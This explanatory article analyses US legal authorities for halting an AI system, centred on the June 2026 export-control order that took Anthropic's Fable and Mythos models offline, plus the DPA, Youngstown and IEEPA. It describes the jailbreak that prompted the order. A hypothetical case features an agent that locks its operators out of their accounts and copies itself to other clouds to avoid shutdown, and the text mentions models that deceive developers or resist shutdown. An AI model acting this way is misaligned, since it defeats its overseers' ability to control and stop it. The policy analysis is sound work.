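# Existing Government Emergency Powers That Could Be Used to Order an AI System Halted

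## What a halt order is and what makes a power usable

Emergency powers are legal authorities that let officials act faster, or with fewer procedural steps, than ordinary law allows. Most governments have them for wars, epidemics, blackouts and financial crises, and legislatures wrote nearly all of them before anyone worried about switching off an artificial intelligence (AI) system for safety. Until June 2026, whether they could be used for that purpose was discussed mostly in law reviews. That month, a US Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from two new models made by the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the models went offline worldwide. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) described the order as the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model.

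A halt order is a binding government or court order that has the effect of stopping an AI system from running or being available. The Commerce order was a halt order by this definition even though it did not mention a shutdown. The authority behind it was an emergency power, but no president had to declare an emergency to use it.

People easily confuse two other government actions with halting an AI system, and Anthropic faced both in the same year. One is forcing a company to supply its system, which keeps the system running for a customer the company has turned away. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute for directing private industry, to obtain Anthropic's Claude models on the Pentagon's terms. The company had refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What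 the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

The other is a government stopping its own use of a system. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began removing Claude from its computers, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington let it continue by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) notes that a federal judge in California had earlier found the Pentagon's conduct illegal in a separate case that depended on a different rule. Even where the label stands, it applies only to the department's systems and work done for the department, so everyone else can go on using Claude.

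A halt order can target a system at several points, each controlled by a different party. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and is available to users over the internet, can cut off user access. A developer can end its own training run. Anyone with a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training, can delete that copy, or run the model if they have enough computing power. Cloud companies and data center operators control servers, carriers control network links, and utilities control electricity.

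### How a US president gets emergency powers

According to *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (Wirkus, 2026), a declaration of national emergency lets a president temporarily use authorities that Congress approved earlier. The declaration does not add to those authorities. The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) ended powers left over from old declarations and set the procedure for new ones.

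The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under section 301, no official may use any emergency power until the president names the provisions of law under which the government will act, either in the declaration or in an executive order. Declaring an AI emergency would therefore not be enough on its own to let the president halt a system.

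An emergency ends when the president proclaims its end, when Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it, or on its anniversary, unless the president gives notice of renewal in the preceding 90 days. Each house must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. A resolution gets up to 15 calendar days in committee and a floor vote within three more days, first in one house and then in the other, but either house can vote to set these deadlines aside. Ending an emergency does not cancel penalties incurred while it lasted, so a company that defied a halt order could still be penalized afterwards.

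In practice Congress has little power over a president who disagrees. As passed in 1976, the National Emergencies Act let both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Ending an emergency over a president's objection now takes two-thirds of Congress (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). The Act also does not define an emergency. When Donald Trump declared one in 2019 to fund a border wall, unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and he remarked, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster" (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Courts often treat a challenge to the declaration itself as a political question that is not theirs to decide.

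Within the government, only the president or Congress could legally declare an AI emergency, and a president could do it easily. Senator Bernie Sanders declared one in a speech on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, but *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that the speech changed no law.

The harder part is finding a statute that fits. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 136 statutory powers available in a national emergency as of September 2019, 13 of which require Congress to make the declaration. By Diamond's count, nearly 100 provisions require only a declaration. Even so, a power that is easy to invoke is no use here if it cannot be applied to a computer program. One of Diamond's examples is a waiver of limits on how the president directs investment in domestic industry, and it is hard to see how that would stop a model from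 running.

Courts enforce the limits of these statutes even when they let the emergency declaration stand. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, does not allow a president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Trump had declared emergencies to support the tariffs, but the declarations did not expand the powers the statute gave him.

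An executive order cannot fill the gap either. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, explains in a commentary on a different AI order that an executive order is not a statute. A president can use one to announce policy and direct executive branch officials, but a private company has to obey it only to the extent that a law or the Constitution authorizes it.

### The steel seizure of 1952

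The leading case on whether the Constitution alone could authorize a halt order is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). It was about keeping factories open, the opposite of a halt, but the constitutional question is the same.

In December 1950, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman proclaimed a national emergency. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court barred the seizure on April 30, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June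 2, 55 days after his order.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, said that a president's power to issue such an order must come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The government called the Defense Production Act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, but Black gave that argument no weight. He also rejected the argument that command of the armed forces includes the power to take over private industry at home.

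Lawyers today rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential action by its relation to Congress:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is likely to turn on events more than on theory.
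3. The act goes against what Congress has expressed or implied. Power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the president only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

The government conceded that Congress had not authorized the steel seizure. Jackson found that Congress had already set out three statutory procedures for securing production, none of which Truman had used. He therefore concluded that the seizure conflicted with Congress's will, and the Court struck it down.

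A halt order based on a statute that plainly fits would enjoy the strong presumption Jackson described. A president with no statute would have to argue that Congress has been silent about stopping AI systems, and the strength of that argument may depend on what Congress does next. In ruling against Truman, Black cited Congress's 1947 rejection of an amendment allowing emergency seizures in labor disputes. Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI has been stuck in committee since September 2026, which is weaker evidence of Congress's position than a vote. If Congress voted down a shutdown power, a president who later claimed one would be in a position close to Truman's.

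Jackson also suspected that the framers of the Constitution left out a general emergency power because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." He concluded from foreign experience that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

### Five questions and three test cases

A power can exist on paper and still be useless against a particular system. Five questions bring out the difference.

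1. Who decides? Some powers belong to the president personally, while a bureau or a judge can use others without the White House. The person matters as well as the office: the Associated Press reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.
2. On what trigger? The trigger is the finding or event the law requires. IEEPA, for example, covers only threats that come at least in substantial part from outside the United States, which is awkward if the dangerous model was built in California.
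3. Against which addressee? The addressee is the person or company an order legally binds. An order achieves nothing if its addressee has no means of stopping the system.
4. How fast? The paperwork takes time, and so does the shutdown. Truman's order took effect overnight because the mills' managers were already at their desks.
5. Reviewable by whom? The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* confirms that courts can review how a president exercises emergency powers. What often matters more is interim relief, a court's temporary suspension of an order while its legality is decided. The steel companies won it after 22 days and lost it within hours. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic, faced with a DPA order, would comply under protest and ask at once for a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

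The answers change with the system, so the same three cases serve as a test of every power.

Case 1 is a hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger. For example, officials believe the model gives attackers too much help in finding software flaws, but the developer has run its own tests and disagrees. Stopping the model is technically simple because one company controls all access to it. The dispute is over whether the conditions for using the power are met and whether the order would be upheld on review, and the developer has good lawyers.

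In case 2, a small firm has built an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, and runs it on rented US servers from its own copy of a model's weights. The agent has locked the firm out of its accounts. Nobody disputes the danger, and the firm would gladly obey a halt order, but it can no longer stop the agent. The developer of the underlying model has no control over the firm's copy either. The order would have to go to the company that rents out the servers, which has done nothing wrong and may not know which of its machines are involved. If the agent has started copies with a second cloud company, one order will not be enough.

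Case 3 is a foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The developer is hard to reach under US law, and by the time officials act, thousands of people may hold copies. The rules that worked against Anthropic look weak here, because US export controls generally exclude software that its makers have published without restriction. An order could still bind companies that host the model in the issuing country. It is doubtful that this would count as a halt, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could keep running the model.

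### What the 2024 survey of existing powers found

The Institute for Law & AI had already reviewed many of the same statutes in its 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It asked whether the government could track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release without new legislation. Its short answer was no. It then ranked the authorities that might partly serve those purposes, starting with the DPA, followed by export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. The less promising authorities included Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (cited in the memo by its code number, 606(c)), which gives the president wartime and emergency powers over communications, as well as foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act and the laws on biological and chemical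 weapons. The institute deliberately included unlikely options and did not estimate how any of them would fare in court.

A licensing regime has to cover an industry for years, whereas a halt order may need to bind only one company for a week, so the ranking of powers for oversight and licensing may not apply to halting. The DPA ranked first partly because the government can use it to collect information, which does not halt a system. Section 706 ranked low because no court has tested it against AI, but it includes a shutdown power. Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction in *Governing AI R&D*. They think a standing system of government approval for AI models would need new legislation, because courts are wary of agencies that claim sweeping authority from vague statutes, but that emergency law may permit restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency.

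In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Ball and Frazier examined the narrower question of whether a president could force developers to submit models for testing before release. They considered the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act and found none of them a sound basis. Five weeks later the Commerce Department used export controls, which were not among the powers they had considered, to stop two models.

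## Export-control letters and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic's models came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main US law on goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under the act, the executive branch can require a license to export such an item, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through its Export Administration Regulations.

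Companies usually check a published control list to find out whether a product needs an export license. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a list entry for the weights of advanced AI models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, so no list entry covered Anthropic's new models in June 2026.

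Two features of the regulations made a halt possible anyway. One is the deemed-export rule in section 734.13. Under this rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person counts as exporting it to the country that person comes from, even if the sharing happens in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with companies incorporated abroad. This includes an engineer working in San Francisco on a work visa.

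The other is the "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a given export. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule on the subject. A company that receives a letter can apply for a license but may not make the export until it has one.

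### From launch to restoration

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

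Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company, a global telecom firm, had lost its access and that the threat had been unnecessary.

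Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and had told Anthropic about it. The crisis began on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

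On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

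Some accounts, including one in The Decoder, count the 90 minutes from the letter, but Herrera and Nolan agree with Axios that the ultimatum came before the letter. By their account, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running, and Anthropic switched them off only after it received a legal order, which took less than five hours.

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export the two models "to any destination worldwide" or to provide them to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. The requirement would last until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he also explained how to apply for a license. He gave no details of the security concern.

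Over the weekend Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who in the administration would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A customer sued on June 23.

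On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

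He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1. Both rounds of relief changed the license requirement rather than granting licenses.

### The disputed jailbreak

The government argued that Amazon's researchers had reached dangerous hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. Administration sources also complained that the company had dismissed the jailbreak report.

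Anthropic's publicity made the government's alarm easier to understand. The company had held back an earlier Mythos model because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that Anthropic had made the legal case against itself through its branding.

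According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

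Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Her view and the comparisons both reached the public through Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

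If the comparisons are right, the order did little to keep this skill from China or Russia, since a Chinese model already had it. The government still had an argument for stopping first and testing afterwards. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and officials with one day's notice could not rule out that Amazon's method was the start of one. That argument applies equally to other companies' models of similar ability, though an administration official told Axios that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos.

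### The terms for lifting the controls

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the controls ended after Anthropic made three commitments, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable, the two models the order covered. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

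Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable now refuses harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and it passes refused requests to an older model. The company promised designated government partners early access to significant new models and a share of its computing power for government testing and research.

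The public record does not show which of these steps satisfied the department. When he announced the withdrawal, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Although the administration's own executive order of June 2 had made government testing of new models voluntary, "approve" describes the result accurately, because Fable went back on sale only when Commerce agreed.

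### Whether using a model exports it

Lutnick cited two legal provisions and gave little argument for either, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct the theory. It has four premises:

1. The model is an item that export law controls.
2. When foreigners use the model remotely, Anthropic releases it to them, which counts as an export.
3. The risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the model justifies a worldwide license requirement, under 15 CFR 744.22.
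4. Commerce may place interim controls on the model as an emerging technology, under 50 U.S.C. 4817.

Either provision alone might support the order, but only if the model is a controlled item and remote use of it is an export.

#### The model as a controlled item

The weights are the strongest candidate for a controlled item, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself." But Lutnick named the models in his letter, without mentioning their weights. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) says that this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations do include "models" in their definition of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996.

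The definition of technology is also a problem. It covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. Harvard Law Review adds that Anthropic might have relied on section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. This defense seems weak for Fable, which hundreds of millions of people could use but Anthropic never let them download.

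#### Remote use as a release

Most of the legal objections concern the second premise. A Fable user types a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Businesses have relied on the opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the BIS website after the order. BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

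The regulations also treat giving source code, which programmers write and read, to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, but they don't treat giving that person object code, the version a computer runs, as one. A customer using Fable gets less than someone who receives object code, because the customer doesn't get a copy of the program.

Congress has been working on the same gap. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote after the vote that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports. The Senate sponsors said that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Sen. McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). The House had little reason to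 pass the bill if Commerce already had the power it used in June.

A pending bill is only modest evidence that an agency lacks a power, though, because legislators sometimes settle a dispute by writing down a power the agency already has. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and it was still pending when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it on June 25. In November, BIS issued a rule that addresses remote access to advanced chips by controlling shipments of the chips, as it would have to do without the new authority. This is the latest sign, if an indirect one, that the bill has not become law.

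Enacting the bill might not settle the question for AI models either. The Senate version applies to cloud infrastructure services, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the bill's definition of them is too narrow. Renting a server clearly counts as infrastructure, but it is less clear that a chatbot subscription does.

#### Replies for the government

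One reply is that remote access can gradually give away the model itself through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it could hardly deny the risk. Harvard Law Review again cites object code as a counterexample. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, but the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also had little to do with officials' concern on June 12, which was Amazon's jailbreak.

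Rozenshtein suggests a better reply based on the model's output. If Fable writes instructions that someone needs to build or use controlled hacking tools, those instructions could themselves be technology, and Anthropic would release them whenever a foreign user received them. This avoids the argument about whether a user ever receives the model.

This theory fits the June order badly, however. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and identified no dangerous category of output. Most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would have to defend the ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The theory would be much stronger against a model with no working filters.

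#### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Section 744.22 lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' publicly reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country, and the firm found no precedent for using the section that way. Commerce might argue that a Chinese agency could easily use an account opened in Canada. That would justify checks on foreign customers, but it is a weaker reason to lock out a British hospital or Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

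Section 4817 has no such list of countries. It authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The four House members read the section as requiring an interagency and public-notice process before Commerce identifies such a technology, and they asked whether the department had followed it. Anthropic received the letter less than a day after the first warning, so it is hard to see when Commerce could have given public notice.

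Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." The weakest premise is that remote use is a release, because BIS had taken the opposite view. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same night, as companies facing criminal penalties usually do.

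### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, the White House restricted another company's model without issuing an order. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked a US developer to restrict a model before its launch.

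OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it gave around 20 approved companies a preview of the model, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said it was doing so "at their request," and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the process was not "quite" what the company thought optimal.

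The limits ended in early July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as the government lifting its restrictions, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June 2 executive order, which rules out mandatory federal licensing of model releases.

Legally, the official was right. The request had no trigger, bound nobody and gave a court nothing to suspend. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen Commerce take a competitor's two best models off the market after that competitor turned down a similar request. A person familiar with the June 12 letter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." The threat would probably have less effect on a developer that was sure it could win in court or had little left to lose.

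### Later use of the letters

No second letter of this kind aimed at an AI model had become public by early December 2026. Because the letters are private, this is weaker evidence that none was sent than it would be for published orders. Commerce could hardly hide a letter that removed a popular model, since customers would notice, but a letter that kept an unreleased model from foreign customers might never become public.

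BIS has also regulated remote access through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, summarized in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to stop those companies from training advanced models on US chips. The rule controls hardware and does not restrict the use of a finished model.

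The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the list entry for model weights. Officials could still write a new entry to control a whole class of models. Mayer Brown suggests using the existing temporary category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would at least know in advance which capabilities concern the government. Until officials add an entry, the private letter is the tool available to them.

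### The three test cases

Case 1, the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger, is close to what happened in June. Commerce decided alone, based on its own finding of risk, so Anthropic's disagreement caused no delay. Anthropic controlled the model completely. Although the order was addressed only to Anthropic, the company also cut off customers who reached Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

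The order became a total halt because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in time. The order applied immediately, with criminal penalties for mistakes, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States. Even Mythos, which only selected organizations could use, was affected. Many of those organizations presumably employ foreign nationals, which would explain why Lutnick explicitly exempted such employees on June 26.

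A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship or residency could have cut off the foreign ones and kept serving the rest. The letter would not apply to a model that runs on US servers for US persons only, because that involves no export. A defense contractor with an all-citizen staff could keep using the model. The developer's own American employees could also keep using it inside the company, where the most capable models run before anyone else has access to them. A letter could also bar foreign researchers from handling the weights of a model in training, and Rozenshtein thinks that control would fit the law best. It would hurt a laboratory that depends on foreign talent, but the training run could continue without those researchers.

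Export-control letters are an unreliable way for officials to shut down a dangerous AI system. The June order worked because of how Anthropic ran its service, and other developers can now prepare for such an order by checking who their customers are.

In case 2, a letter to the small firm would be useless, because the firm has already lost control of its agent. A letter to the cloud company might keep the agent from escaping abroad by forbidding the company to let the agent's weights leave the country, if the weights were not already public. The agent could still keep running where it was, and it could copy itself to a second US cloud company, since moving data between two American companies is not an export.

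Officials might stretch the legal theory behind the June order and tell the cloud company that an export takes place whenever the agent deals with a foreigner. A cautious company that knew which machines to look at might then shut them all down to avoid prosecution. The halt would depend on the company's fear of a doubtful legal claim, and officials in a real emergency would do better to ask the company for help directly.

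In case 3, the foreign model with downloadable weights, the letter achieves almost nothing because section 734.7 exempts published software. Even if Commerce persuaded a court that the exemption did not apply, a letter to a US hosting company would cut off only its foreign customers, and Americans could keep using the model through that company.

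## Emergency economic powers: sanctions and technology bans

Unlike export controls, IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, covers what enters the country as well as what leaves it. Presidents mostly use it to freeze foreigners' assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. In 2020 Donald Trump used it to try to ban two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat, but courts blocked both bans before any part took effect. Those cases are the nearest precedent for using emergency economic powers to take a software service away from its users.

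### How IEEPA works

Congress created IEEPA in 1977 by splitting up the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law that presidents had come to use in peacetime. The older law now applies only in wartime. To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI reported in 2024 that presidents had relied only or mainly on IEEPA for 65 of the 71 emergencies they had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

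Acting against an AI system might not require a new emergency declaration. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis. Presidents have also declared emergencies over cyberattacks from abroad (2015) and technology from foreign adversaries (2019). In 2023, Joe Biden relied on the cyberattack emergency to direct the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

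The powers in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* range from investigating a transaction to prohibiting it. They cover acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing or exporting property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", if either the property or the person dealing in it is subject to US jurisdiction.

Several features of IEEPA would help an official who needed to halt an AI system quickly. The act covers holding and using property, so an order could apply to software that someone already has. Officials may "direct and compel" as well as forbid, which could cover an instruction to switch off a server. Since 2001 they have been able to block property while they are still investigating it. The act protects anyone who complies in good faith, so a cloud provider that cut off a customer under an IEEPA order should not have to pay damages for breach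 of contract. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation, and willful violators face prosecution.

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance", send it a report immediately after using the powers, and report again every six months. If a company sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees. Before the 2020 injunctions, courts had generally accepted very broad uses of the act, though their deference had limits, according to Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed* (2020).

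To defend a halt order, the government would have to show that the danger comes substantially from abroad and that a foreigner has an interest in the property. It would also have to show that Congress authorized this kind of action and that the exemptions for communications do not apply.

### A foreign threat from an American model

If the model was built in California, the government would probably argue that the threat comes from its foreign users. The danger that foreign hackers will use the model to break into American networks has a foreign source, wherever the developer is based. The worry Lutnick stated in June, that foreign military intelligence would get hold of Anthropic's models, would meet the test in the same way. The words "substantial part" also allow some of the danger to be domestic.

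The argument is much weaker when the model itself is the danger. If an American system deceives its American developer or resists shutdown, the threat began in the United States, and a declaration blaming foreigners would look like a pretext.

Courts might not stop such a declaration, however. In the tariff case, the government argued that nobody could review the president's declaration. The Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, without deciding whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were unusual and extraordinary threats. A developer would probably have more success arguing that the president had gone beyond the powers IEEPA lists.

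### Software as property

The most useful ruling on software as property came from a cryptocurrency case. In 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most US sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash, software that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

Tornado Cash ran on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that act automatically when a user sends them a request. In 2020 its developers held a ceremony, with more than 1,100 participants, that permanently removed everyone's ability to change or delete at least 20 of these programs. Six users sued over the sanctions.

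In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that OFAC could not block the unchangeable Tornado Cash programs because they were not property (Willett, 2024). Property must be something a person can own, and owning it requires some control over it, usually including the power to keep others out. Nobody had any control over these programs. They kept running despite the sanctions, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. Some other Tornado Cash programs could still be changed, and Willett noted that the developers could have disconnected those.

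An AI model is easier to control than one of those programs because each copy of the weights is a file on somebody's machine, and that person can delete it or refuse access to it. A hosted model therefore counts as property under this ruling, and so should a single downloaded copy. An order against every copy of a published model is harder to defend under the ruling, because once thousands of people have the file, nobody can keep anyone else from using it. Officials would do better to name the companies that hold copies than to name the model.

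### The foreign interest

For an American model, the foreign interest is harder to establish. A contract with a foreign customer might qualify, since OFAC defines property to include contracts and services "of any nature". According to the Harvard Law Review, OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services.

The government could use IEEPA on this basis to bar a developer from serving foreign customers without having to prove that answering a prompt is an export, the weakest premise of the June order. But when an American customer buys access to an American model from an American company, no foreigner is a party to the sale. The government might point to a foreign shareholder in the developer, but a shareholder owns part of the company, not its weights. On that theory, nearly every listed American company would hold foreign property, and it is hard to imagine courts accepting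 it.

A Chinese company that runs its own chatbot clearly has an interest in the service. When it gives its weights away, it may keep some rights under the license and a copyright in the weights, if weights can be copyrighted. It receives no payment and has no control over the copies. The word "any" helps the government, but no court has decided whether such a limited interest is enough.

### What the tariff ruling left standing

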